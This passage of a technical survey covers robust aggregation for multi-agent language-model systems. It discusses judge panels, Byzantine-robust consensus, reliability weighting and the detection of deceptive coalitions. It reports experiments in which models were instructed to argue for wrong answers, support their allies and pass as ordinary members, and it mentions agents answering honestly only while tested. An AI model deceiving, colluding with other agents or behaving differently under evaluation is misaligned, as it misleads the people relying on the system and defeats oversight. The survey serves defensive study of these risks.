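The proof constructs a situation in which the adversaries make the same counts of reports possible under either answer. In an example with five experts, one is an adversary and the honest ones are right 80% of the time. When the answer is 1, all four honest experts report 1 with probability 73.3%, and only one does with probability 26.7%. When the answer is 0, none of them reports 1 with probability 73.3%, and three do with probability 26.7%. The adversary always reports the wrong answer, so the aggregator receives either four reports of 1 or one, whichever answer is right. Its best strategy is to follow the majority, which is wrong 26.7% of the time. The ideal forecaster never errs, because four or one honest reports of 1 occur only when the answer is 1, and three or none only when it is 0. No rule has a regret below 26.7% in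 this situation, and the trimmed mean has no higher regret in any other, so it is optimal.

The theorem holds only while the share of adversaries, γ = k/n, is small enough. The general condition depends on the experts' error rates and on how likely each answer is beforehand. If both answers are equally likely and each honest expert is right with probability p, it reduces to

γ ≤ 1 − 1/(2p).

At this limit, correct honest reports make up half of all reports on average. The limit is 37.5% for experts who are right 80% of the time and 16.7% for experts who are right 60% of the time. Above the limit, the rule with the best worst-case performance gives the same answer whatever the experts report.

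In the same special case, the regret is (1 − p)(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ). With p = 0.8, it is 20% without adversaries, 26.7% if one expert in five is an adversary, and 50% at the limit, which is no better than a coin toss. Even without adversaries, the regret equals a single expert's error rate, because the worst case allows correlations that cancel the whole benefit of asking several experts. Since the guarantee covers the worst case, it is a poor forecast of ordinary performance. If the honest experts' errors were independent, for example, a simple majority of five experts, including one adversary, would be wrong only 18.1% of the time.

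A designer rarely knows k, and Guo and Kong calculate that the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in estimating it. The choice of loss matters more. Squared loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the best rule under it is more cautious. In the five-expert example, its output ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, while the trimmed mean's ranges from 0 to 1. Computing this rule requires the experts' error rates. Without them, the rule with the best worst-case performance always outputs one half.

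With more than two options, a similar rule subtracts k votes from every option and follows one of the remaining votes at random. For instance, 10, 5 and 2 votes with k = 3 become 7, 2 and 0, so the leading option wins with probability 7/9. The condition is much stricter than with two options. For four equally likely options and experts who are right 80% of the time, the proof applies only when the share of adversaries is below about 9%.

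Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, adding adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. The randomised version of the trimmed mean and a plain majority vote were both about 96% accurate. So when honest agents are accurate and equally skilled, the optimal rule gains little over voting.

The results are negative when honest experts may know different things. Suppose one honest expert knows the answer to a yes-or-no question and the other honest experts know nothing. The informed expert reports a 100% probability of yes, one adversary reports 100% for no, and everyone else reports 50%. The reports don't show which of the two confident experts is honest, so the output with the best worst case is 50%, however many honest experts there are. With m possible answers, m − 1 adversaries are enough to cause the same problem. Trimming relies on honest agents being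 similar, so it discards an honest agent with rare knowledge as readily as a liar. This can hurt minority groups if only an atypical agent serves them well.

### Panels of judge models

A panel of judge models often rates each answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and reports the mean. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) analyses these panels with Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model. In each case, judge i works properly with probability 1 − α_i, giving scores that scatter around the true ones. With probability α_i, its scores come from an arbitrary distribution.

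Limiting each agent's influence protects against accidents as well as attacks. When a program cannot read a judge's output, it may record zeros for every attribute. Across 13 models, this happened in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another. On the second dataset's multilingual prompts, the smallest model failed in 33% of cases.

Under this model, the mean has a bias of

(1/N) Σ α_i (m_i − y*),

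where y* is the true score and m_i is the average score that judge i gives when corrupted. Since m_i can be any number, the bias has no upper limit, and Acharya and colleagues conclude that adding judges cannot fix it. That conclusion requires scores outside the permitted scale. If a program rejects them, one corrupted judge out of three can move the mean by at most a third of the scale, or 1.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

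RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of scores. With a single attribute, this is the ordinary median. To find it, a program starts at the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, and repeatedly recomputes the weighted mean until the estimate stops changing. Unlike a trimmed mean, the geometric median doesn't require guessing how many judges are corrupted. It also uses all the attributes together. Scores of 0 for helpfulness and 5 for correctness may each look ordinary, but the pair stands out if the other judges gave about 2.5 for both.

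For small panels, the useful guarantee is a geometric fact. Suppose that a share 1 − α of the judges, with α below one half, give scores within distance r of the true ones. Wherever the remaining scores lie, the geometric median is then within

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the true scores. With one corrupted judge out of three, this is 1.15r, and with two out of five it is 1.34r. Two corrupted judges out of three can push the result anywhere. If each judge fails independently in 30% of cases, at least two of three fail together in 21.6% of cases.

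Acharya and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the probability that enough judges will be close to the truth, but it is weak for small panels. For independent judges, the bound is 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where α is now the average failure rate and the margin β must be smaller than 1/2 − α. With three judges, the bound cannot exceed 31%, even if α = 0. With α = 0.3, a bound of 95% requires at least 150 judges.

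The version for correlated judges is weaker still. It gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/(β²M), where M is the number of independent judges to which the panel is equivalent. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45–0.53 in whether two judges were close to the truth on the same case. At these values, M is about 1.5 for three judges and stays below 2.3 however large the panel is. Because β is less than one half, the formula then gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee at any panel size.

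The geometric median's advantage over the mean depends on the type of corruption. Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three models and replaced up to 50% of the judges' ratings with corrupted ones. When a corrupted judge gave each attribute either the lowest or the highest score at random, the geometric median reduced the error by about 19% compared with the mean. When the corrupted scores were unbounded, it reduced the error by orders of magnitude. However, that attack added 10 points and a wildly varying random number to scores on short scales, so a range check would have caught most of it. For ordinary random errors around the truth, the mean is the better rule.

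In one comparison, the error of Mistral-Large-3, a model with 675 billion parameters, was 1.31 times that of a panel with 38 billion parameters in total. But the experiment also corrupted 30% of the large model's ratings, and a single judge has no other ratings to offset a corrupted one. The result supports using a panel when every judge is equally exposed to failure, but it is weaker evidence for choosing a panel over a large judge that rarely fails.

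### Filtering peers without a leader

Some systems have no central aggregator, so the agents must agree on an answer themselves. If one agent leads and is deceptive, it can delay the decision or get a poor answer accepted. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) remove the leader. Evaluator agents score the candidate answers, and the system takes the geometric median of their scores, which resists attack as long as most evaluators are honest.

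*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Anchored Consensus, a method in which each agent filters the answers it receives. Every agent first answers alone and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. It then sends the answer to its neighbours in the network and rates each answer it receives. Among the answers it rates below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It then revises its own answer using the ones it kept, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

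For example, suppose that F = 3 and an agent rates its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It discards the last three answers and keeps the one rated 0.6. Senders cannot raise their standing by claiming high confidence, because only the receiver's rating counts.

The method assumes that no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. Lee and colleagues count weak honest agents as Byzantine, because frequent mistakes do the same damage as lies. The network must also be "(F + 1)-robust", meaning that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. Every agent then has at least F + 1 neighbours, so the filter always leaves it at least one message. Even after every agent discards F messages, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.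 A network of seven agents that all read one another is (F + 1)-robust for F up to 3.

Under these assumptions, a reliable agent keeps only answers that it rates at least as high as the lowest-rated answer from any reliable agent. This doesn't guarantee that the answers it keeps are correct. An agent that rates a persuasive wrong answer highly will keep it, and an overconfident agent may throw away the corrections it needs.

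Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on the confidence each sender reports. In most tests, four strong agents worked with two weak ones and one adversary. On the HMMT problems, the four strong agents worked with three adversaries and no weak agents. The adversaries sent a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after six rounds in networks where every agent reads all the others.

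| Questions and strong model | Self-Anchored Consensus | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
| Common sense (30 questions), GPT-5 | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

The attack targets CP-WBFT's weak point, so CP-WBFT is easy to beat. A plain majority vote is a harder baseline. On the HMMT problems, four of the seven agents were right every time before they exchanged anything, so a majority vote would have scored 100%. Self-Anchored Consensus lost 7 points and used 13 model calls per agent, compared with one for a vote. But it did raise weaker agents' accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 55%.

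The adversaries in these tests also made no special effort to persuade the agents that rated them. The defence depends entirely on those ratings, so how well it resists skilled arguments remains unknown.

### Robust rules compared with trust weights from the consensus

A long-running system could also track which agents strayed from the group's result and give them less weight. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) at the company DGrid AI compared this approach with the median and the trimmed mean. They simulated a network that pays its members for running language models. Five evaluators score the outputs, and the combined score determines the pay.

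The evaluators were small models that measure how similar an output is to a reference answer, a simpler task than a language model judge performs. Tian and colleagues used word overlap with the same reference as a proxy for quality. With no attackers present, the mean of the five scores had a correlation of 0.581 with this measure, compared with 0.725 for the trimmed mean, 0.748 for the median and 0.754 for the best single evaluator. One evaluator tended to give good outputs low scores, with a correlation of −0.487 with quality. This made the mean less accurate, but the median and the trimmed mean limited the effect from the first case onwards.

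The trust weights worked differently. Each evaluator started with a weight w of 1, and after every case the system updated it to

w × [1 + λ(0.5 − d)].

Here λ sets the speed of learning, and d is the distance between the evaluator's score and the combined score, as a fraction of the 10-point scale. Any evaluator within 5 points of the combined score therefore gains weight. The average distance was about 0.1 for four evaluators and 0.21 for the misleading one, so all five tended to gain. Once all the weights reach their upper limit, the weighted mean equals the plain mean. The rule is also circular, because the weights help determine the combined score, which then determines the weights.

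Tian and colleagues next made 80% of the evaluators malicious and measured how much the average pay for outputs changed. Since the outputs were the same, the average pay would not change under an ideal rule.

| Attack by 80% of evaluators | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
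| Lower every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raise every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The trust weights did almost exactly as well as the plain mean in all four attacks. The median and trimmed mean have identical columns because the system drew three evaluators per output, and dropping the lowest and highest of three scores leaves the median. Both did worse than the mean when the attackers all pushed scores in one direction. With four of the five evaluators malicious, every draw of three included at least two malicious ones, so the median followed their scores, while the mean still gave any honest evaluator in the draw a third of the weight.

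This is one flawed updating formula in one simulation. A threshold below 5 points might have separated the evaluators better, but the circularity would remain. Tian and colleagues suggest adding occasional tasks with better supervision, so the weights would draw partly on evidence from outside the group.

### Corrupted majorities, contagion and free text

No refinement of the median can guarantee a correct answer when a majority of the agents are corrupted. Suppose we don't know which of five agents are honest, and three answer yes while two answer no. The reports are the same whether the three are honest or colluding. A rule that uses only the reports must return the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

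Contagion can create such a majority from a single deceptive agent. In the essay example, suppose the two judges who would have given 7 read the corrupted judge's argument first and lower their scores to 0. The scores are then 0, 0, 0, 6 and 8, and the median is 0. A robust rule protects fully only if the aggregator collects the agents' reports before they read one another's. Self-Anchored Consensus cannot meet this condition after its first round, because its agents revise their answers after reading their neighbours'.

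Free text, such as essays and explanations, has no natural order and therefore no middle answer, so a system has to convert it into something it can compare. It can extract a short final answer from each text and count votes, or ask judges for scores and take the median. It can also turn each text into a vector that represents its meaning, as the Cluster & Filter defence of Wolf and colleagues does, and look for the texts nearest the centre. Each conversion creates a new point of attack. Judges can be misled by a persuasive argument, and two medical answers that differ only in the dose can have nearly the same vector.

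## Estimating how reliable each agent is

The median and the trimmed mean treat all agents alike, so they fail once most agents are deceptive. With an estimate of how often each agent is right, an aggregator can sometimes find the correct answer even when two of three agents argue against it. That estimate usually comes from labelled questions, whose correct answers the system's owner already has.

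### Reliability and its substitutes

An agent's reliability is the probability that it answers correctly on a given kind of task. Reliability can also differ between groups of people, which matters when the system must protect a minority group. Measuring it requires knowing the correct answers, so designers often use things they can observe without those answers.

One substitute is the agents' stated confidence. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026), three language models judged whether claims were true. Their stated confidence averaged about 83%, but they were right about 73% of the time. Weighting their votes by stated confidence gave 73.2% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for a plain majority vote. A deceptive agent can also misreport its confidence.

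Persuasiveness is no better as a guide to reliability, because a persuasive argument can support a wrong answer. When one of the three models was deceptive, a synthesiser that read all the arguments scored 38.0% on a set of medical questions. A majority vote, which ignores arguments, scored 44.2%.

Agreement with the other agents is more informative, but agents can make the same mistake or persuade each other of a wrong answer. In the same experiments, unanimous answers were wrong 18% of the time.

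### The optimal vote on a yes-or-no question

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be right, that the agents' errors are independent, and that agent i is right with probability p_i. If agent i answers yes, that answer is p_i / (1 − p_i) times as likely when yes is right as when no is right. Independence allows us to multiply these ratios across agents. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each agent's vote has the weight

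w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i)).

The aggregator then takes a weighted vote. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule is right more often under these assumptions.

| Reliability | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (natural logarithm) | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0 | −1.39 |

If all agents are equally reliable, the rule is a majority vote. If one is much better than the rest, it may outvote all of them. With reliabilities of 90%, 60% and 60%, the best agent's weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' combined 0.81, so the team always follows it. The team is then right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% under a majority vote.

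On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right 20% of the time has a negative weight, so its yes counts as evidence for no. Reversing its answers makes them right 80% of the time. An agent that is right half the time is useless, because its answer is equally likely whichever option is correct.

Suppose four honest agents are each right 80% of the time and a deceptive fifth is right 20% of the time, all independently. A majority vote is then right 85.0% of the time. Ignoring the deceptive agent and breaking ties at random raises this to 89.6%, and reversing its vote raises it to 94.2%, the same as for five honest agents.

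However, *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) advises ignoring agents that are right less than half the time rather than reversing their votes, because a malicious agent could exploit a negative weight by answering correctly. If the fifth agent did this on every question, the aggregator would turn each correct answer into a wrong vote, and accuracy would fall to 81.9%. Compared with ignoring the agent, reversing its vote gains 4.6 percentage points if its behaviour stays the same and loses 7.7 if it switches to answering correctly.

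### What happens when the weights are slightly wrong

In practice, the weights come from estimated reliabilities. A small error in an estimate often has no effect, because it matters only if it changes which side wins. In the team with reliabilities of 90%, 60% and 60%, any estimate above 69.2% for the best agent leads to the same decisions. Below that, the other two can outvote it, and accuracy drops from 90% to 79.2%.

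Bai and colleagues prove that when reliability estimates are unbiased, the accuracy a designer calculates from them is, on average, the accuracy the system achieves. Unbiased means that agents with an estimate of 70%, for example, have true reliabilities that average 70%. The result holds however imprecise the estimates are, provided the agents answer independently and their true reliabilities vary independently around the estimates.

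The other result limits how much accuracy the system loses by using estimates instead of the true reliabilities. If each true reliability lies within δ_i of its estimate p̂_i, the loss is at most

(1 − A) × [1 − Π (1 − δ_i / (2(1 − p̂_i)))],

where A is the accuracy calculated from the estimates and Π multiplies the terms for all agents. For five agents with estimates of 80% and errors of up to 5 points, the loss is at most 2.8 points. In simulations, the actual loss barely changed with the number of agents.

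Overestimating an agent's reliability seems to do more harm than underestimating it. Bai and colleagues observed this in an example with four agents but did not prove it. They suggest that an overrated agent sways many votes, while an underrated one matters mainly in close votes.

Short records can also produce extreme weights. An agent that gets ten out of ten labelled questions right has an estimated reliability of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. A common remedy is to start from a moderate estimate and adjust it gradually as the agent answers more labelled questions. Deception is harder to correct for. If an agent answers honestly only while it is being tested, its estimated reliability will be too high, and the guarantees for unbiased estimates no longer apply.

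### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating reliabilities without labelled questions. Its simplest version gives each agent one reliability. When an agent is wrong, this version treats every wrong option as equally likely.

Expectation–maximisation estimates each agent's reliability, starting from a guess at the correct answers, usually the majority vote. A program scores each agent against that guess, then uses the scores to compute how probable each option is on every question. It scores the agents again against those probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Agents that often agree with other apparently reliable agents end up with high estimates.

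A fuller version uses a confusion table for each agent. For each correct answer, the table lists how often the agent gives each possible answer. The following invented table describes a deceptive agent on questions with three options.

| Correct answer | Agent says yes | Agent says no | Agent says maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| No | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Maybe | 40% | 55% | 5% |

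If the three options are equally likely beforehand and this agent says "no", the probability of "yes" becomes 85 / (85 + 5 + 55) = 59%, and that of "maybe" becomes 38%. A single reliability of 5% would also make "no" unlikely, but it would leave "yes" and "maybe" tied at 47.5% each. The table is more useful against a deceptive agent whose lies follow a pattern, but it requires estimating more numbers. For K options, each agent's table has K(K − 1) free numbers, which is 6 for three options and 12 for four.

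### Why agreement cannot identify the honest side

On yes-or-no questions, the simple Dawid–Skene model always has two solutions that fit the answers equally well. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 are right 80% of the time and agent 3 is right 20% of the time. All three agree on 16% of the questions, agent 3 disagrees with the other two on 52%, and agents 1 and 2 each disagree with the other two on 16%. These percentages would be the same if agents 1 and 2 were right 20% of the time and agent 3 were right 80% of the time.

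Suppose instead that agents 1 and 2 are the deceptive ones, right 20% of the time, and agent 3 is right 80% of the time. The percentages are the same. If yes and no are equally often correct, even the full record of who said what looks the same, so collecting more answers cannot show which agents are honest. Statisticians call this problem label switching.

The designer has to add an assumption or data beyond the agents' answers. One option is to assume that most agents are right more than half the time, as methods that start from the majority vote do. Using labelled questions is safer, and a few are often enough to show whether an agent's weight should be positive or negative. For example, an agent that is right 20% of the time has a 97% chance of getting fewer than five out of ten questions right.

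Stan and Napoletano show how badly the assumption can fail. With two deceptive agents out of three, the unsupervised estimator rated the deceptive agents as reliable and scored 17.8% on yes-or-no claims. In one of the three runs, it scored 17.5%, while reversing every answer would have scored 82.5%. With three honest agents, it estimated one agent's reliability at almost 100%, copied that agent on all 4,500 trials and scored 65.9%, less than a majority vote.

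With more than two options, the two solutions no longer mirror each other exactly, because you can't identify the right answer just by knowing that another is wrong. But on four-option questions, the estimator still always gave the same answer as a member of the coalition, and it scored 0.1%.

### Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation

In Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation, Stan and Napoletano use labelled questions to estimate each agent's reliability, then apply these estimates to the record of a debate. The method uses only which agent supported or opposed which answer, not how good the arguments were.

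They tested it with a council of three models: Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Each model first proposed an answer. In each of two further rounds, it saw the earlier moves and could propose an answer, concede to another agent's move or challenge one.

A program counts these moves and discards the text of the arguments and the agents' stated confidence. A proposal supports its own answer, a concession supports the answer the agent accepts, and a challenge opposes the answer it targets. For each candidate answer g, the program counts how many of agent i's moves are consistent with g being right (c_i) and how many are not (d_i). A challenge to a rival answer counts as consistent with g.

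With two options that are equally likely beforehand, the probability that g is right is proportional to

Π B(α_i + c_i, β_i + d_i),

with one factor for each agent. B is the beta function, a standard function that here averages over all the reliabilities the agent might have. The numbers α_i and β_i act like imaginary earlier counts of right and wrong moves. With K options, the formula also divides by K − 1 for each move that does not directly support g, because a wrong move could have pointed to any of K − 1 answers.

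The imaginary counts come from the labelled questions. If r_i is the share of agent i's moves on those questions that fitted the correct answer, and r̄ is the average share for the council, the agent's starting estimate is

μ_i = b + κ(r_i − r̄),

limited to the range from 5% to 95%. The program then sets α_i = sμ_i and β_i = s(1 − μ_i). It chooses b, κ and s by testing different values on labelled questions held back for that purpose. Since b is always above one half, the formula assumes that a typical agent is more often right than wrong, which settles the choice between the two mirrored solutions. If each agent makes one move on a yes-or-no question, the rule reduces to a vote with weights log(μ_i / (1 − μ_i)).

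In one of their examples, the correct answer was True and two of the three agents were deceptive. The honest agent first supported True, abandoned that answer in the next round and then returned to it. The calculation below uses b = 0.52, κ = 1 and s = 4.

| Agent | r_i | μ_i | Moves for True | Moves against True | Log-odds added for True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, deceptive | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0 | 3 | 1.18 |
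| 2, deceptive | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3, honest | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |

The total is about 2.1, which gives True a probability of 89%, but a majority vote returned False. Two thirds of the evidence for True came from the deceptive agents answering False.

Stan and Napoletano call this version the per-agent model. Their confusion model replaces each agent's single reliability with a confusion table. It also multiplies the evidence by a factor between 0 and 1, because several moves by one agent on the same question are not independent.

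According to their tests, about 25 labelled questions are enough, but those tests used only honest agents. Even with honest agents, the confusion model's accuracy on the medical questions rose from 51.7% with 25 labels to 57.0% with 200. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, an estimate from 25 questions has a standard error of 8 percentage points. That is usually precise enough to tell a deceptive agent from an honest one, but not to rank honest agents.

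### Results with one or two deceptive agents

The yes-or-no tests combined three sets of 500 claims, on medicine, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions. The other tests were 300 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research from PubMedQA, and 500 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad exam. The council answered every question in each of three runs.

The deceptive agents were language models that were given the correct answer in their prompt and instructed to argue for the most defensible wrong answer, support their allies and behave like ordinary members. They chose a wrong answer in 87–100% of their opening proposals and behaved the same way on the labelled questions.

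The table includes two other methods that use labels. Logistic stacking fits a regression that predicts the correct answer directly from the same counts of moves. A gated vote is a majority vote among the agents that did better than chance on the labelled questions.

| Method | Yes-or-no, all honest | Yes-or-no, one deceptive | Yes-or-no, two deceptive | PubMedQA, two deceptive | MMLU, two deceptive |
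|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% | 20.9% | 43.3% |
| Synthesiser (Mixture-of-Agents) | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% | 22.7% | 66.1% |
| Unsupervised Dawid–Skene | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 0.1% |
| Gated vote | 72.6% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 57.0% | 68.3% |
| Logistic stacking | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Per-agent model | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% | 47.1% | 69.8% |
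| Confusion model | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% | 84.0% | 72.1% |

With two deceptive agents, the confusion model did better on yes-or-no claims than it did with an honest council. This is possible because the deceptive agents knew the correct answers. Their opening proposals on these claims were wrong 87% of the time, so reversing the proposals of just one agent would give the right answer 87% of the time, more often than any honest member did. A real deceptive agent that did not know the answer would reveal less. The results are good evidence that labels can expose a coalition, but the 89.2% is probably higher than it would be in a real attack.

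The gated vote follows the advice of Bai and colleagues to ignore agents whose reliability is below one half. On yes-or-no claims with two deceptive agents, it scored 29 points more than a majority vote but 23 points less than the confusion model. Ignoring the deceptive agents leaves only one honest agent to follow, and the three models had estimated reliabilities of only 68–74% when all were honest.

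### First answers are safer than later ones

The rounds of debate did harm here through contagion, in which honest agents adopt a deceptive agent's answer. Even with a single deceptive agent, this happened at rates of 10.9% on the yes-or-no claims, 18.6% on PubMedQA and 2.9% on MMLU. When Stan and Napoletano reran both of their models using only the opening proposals, accuracy under attack was higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. On yes-or-no claims with two deceptive agents, accuracy rose from about 74% to 93.3% for the per-agent model and from 89.2% to 93.6% for the confusion model.

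The best defence in these tests was therefore a weighted vote on the answers agents gave before reading one another's, as Stan and Napoletano also say. With first answers only, the simpler per-agent model came within half a point of the confusion model on yes-or-no claims. On PubMedQA with two deceptive agents, the simpler model still scored only 58.8%, compared with 89.6% for the confusion model.

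Debate also added little when all agents were honest. On the yes-or-no claims, the later rounds changed 353 of 4,500 decisions, of which 185 became right and 168 became wrong. The balance was better on MMLU, where 82 became right and 51 became wrong.

Counting moves also gives agents a reason to make more moves. In an early version of the attack, deceptive agents repeated their proposal in every round and made almost three proposals per question, while honest agents made about one. The majority vote's accuracy fell to 29%. The per-agent model's accuracy rose to 99.6%, because it had already learned to count those agents' proposals as evidence against the answers they proposed. Stan and Napoletano treated both figures as artefacts and redesigned the attack so that each agent made one move per round. A system that counts moves should impose the same limit.

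### Where the method loses

When the agents are honest, some other methods are more accurate than the confusion model. ArgLLMs, a system in which one model writes arguments about a claim and another scores them, reached 78.8% on the yes-or-no claims, compared with 75.8% for the confusion model. ArgLLMs costs about $0.0015 per question and uses a stronger model as its scorer, whereas Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation needs no model calls beyond the debate. A plain majority vote was also slightly more accurate than the confusion model on PubMedQA (61.9% compared with 60.4%) and MMLU (77.0% compared with 76.2%).

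ArgLLMs kept its accuracy when the council was attacked, but only because it never uses the council. When Stan and Napoletano put the deceptive instructions into ArgLLMs' own argument writer, its accuracy fell by 24–28 points.

On MMLU under attack, logistic stacking beat the confusion model by 2 points with two deceptive agents and by 6 points with one, probably because the letters A to D mean something different on every question, while PubMedQA's yes, no and maybe keep their meaning. To test this explanation, Stan and Napoletano randomly relabelled the options on each question. With two deceptive agents, the confusion model's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 74.0% on PubMedQA and hardly changed on MMLU. About 10 points of its PubMedQA accuracy therefore depended on the deceivers' preference for particular words.

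The per-agent model's probabilities are more accurate than raw vote shares, but this advantage is easy to match with labelled questions. On the yes-or-no claims with honest agents, the model's probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by 1.6 points on average. Using the winner's share of the votes as a probability gave an average gap of 16 points, which a standard correction fitted to labelled questions reduced to 0.6 points.

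In all these tests, the deceptive agents kept the same positions in the council and behaved the same way throughout. The method does worse when they start out honest, swap positions or change which wrong answers they prefer.

### Optimal Weight and Inverse Surprising Popularity

For many tasks, no one has labelled questions. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, start from the weights they would use if they knew the reliabilities, then estimate those reliabilities from how one agent's answer predicts another's. Optimal Weight extends the log-odds rule to K options by giving agent i the weight

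w_i = log((K − 1)p_i / (1 − p_i)).

An agent that is right 80% of the time on four-option questions gets a weight of log 12, or 2.48. The weight is zero at 25%, the success rate of a random guess. If errors are independent and the order of the options is shuffled for each question, no rule based on the same answers and reliabilities is right more often than voting with these weights.

To see how agreement can reveal reliability, take three agents answering yes-or-no questions. Two agents agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agents 1 and 2 agree with probability

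a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Combining the three pairs gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If the agreement rates are a₁₂ = 74%, a₁₃ = 66% and a₂₃ = 62%, the right-hand side is 0.64. So 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and agent 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. This ambiguity is another instance of label switching. Ai and colleagues assume that every agent does at least as well as guessing, so they choose the higher value. For larger teams, their program searches for the reliabilities that best match all the observed frequencies.

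Inverse Surprising Popularity doesn't require estimating each agent's reliability. It adapts surprising popularity, a rule published in 2017 by Drazen Prelec and colleagues. Surprising popularity picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted from the voters' own answers. It can help when a crowd shares a misconception, but it does worse than a majority vote in Ai and colleagues' model.

For each option, the inverse rule computes the probability that each agent would choose that option if a given peer had answered differently, and averages this probability over the peers. It then adds up the averages for all agents and subtracts the total from the option's actual votes. The option with the largest difference wins.

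In an example with four agents, two are always right and two guess at random. Suppose the reliable agents say yes and the guessers say no, which ties the vote. If one reliable agent had said no, the other would have too, so its probability of saying yes would be 0. A guesser's answer doesn't help predict any other agent's, and no other agent's answer helps predict a guesser's, so the probability in those cases is 0.5. Averaged over an agent's three peers, the probability of yes is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 1/3 for each reliable agent and 1/2 for each guesser. The expected number of yes votes is therefore 1.67. The actual number is 2, which is higher, so the rule returns yes. Over all cases, the rule is right 100% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote and 75% for surprising popularity.

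Ai and colleagues prove that the inverse rule gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than majority voting does, as long as no agent is worse than guessing. The extra lead shrinks as the number of options grows. In simulations with agent reliabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the inverse rule scored 90.5% on two-option questions, compared with 85.1% for majority voting and 91.4% for Optimal Weight when it was given the true reliabilities.

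Other tests used real models and no labels. The table shows results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The task in UltraFeedback is to choose the better of two responses, and the task in the ARMMAN questions is to predict which mothers will drop out of a health information programme.

| Questions | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated reliabilities | Best single model |
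|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are modest for these four models but larger for weaker teams, exceeding 9 points in some cases. On MMLU, using the best model alone would have been better, although identifying it requires labels.

### Whether these assumptions survive deception

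Ai and colleagues did not test deceptive agents, and they write that language models have no incentive to give wrong answers on purpose. A deceptive agent breaks their assumption that every agent does at least as well as guessing. They suggest excluding agents that do worse than guessing, but identifying them requires labelled questions or an assumption about who is honest.

If the deceptive agents are a minority and err independently, a designer may need only the weaker assumption that most agents answer yes-or-no questions correctly more than half the time. The designer could then choose the solution that fits this assumption, which would give the deceptive agents negative weights.

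Coordination is harder to handle because it breaks the assumption of independent errors. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to questions of varying difficulty, which make agents fail together, but not to agents that agree to choose the same wrong answer. Suppose two agents always give the same wrong answer to four-option questions. If errors were independent, two agents could agree every time only if both were always right, so this pair's agreement raises their estimated reliability. Their frequent disagreement with honest agents lowers it, so the outcome depends on how many honest agents there are.

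The closest test to a coordinating coalition used 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 17.2% of them, Inverse Surprising Popularity on 18.7% and Optimal Weight on 24.8%. The models were honest but sometimes made the same mistake, and their answers to other questions still showed which of them were better. Those other answers would no longer help if a coalition coordinated on every question.

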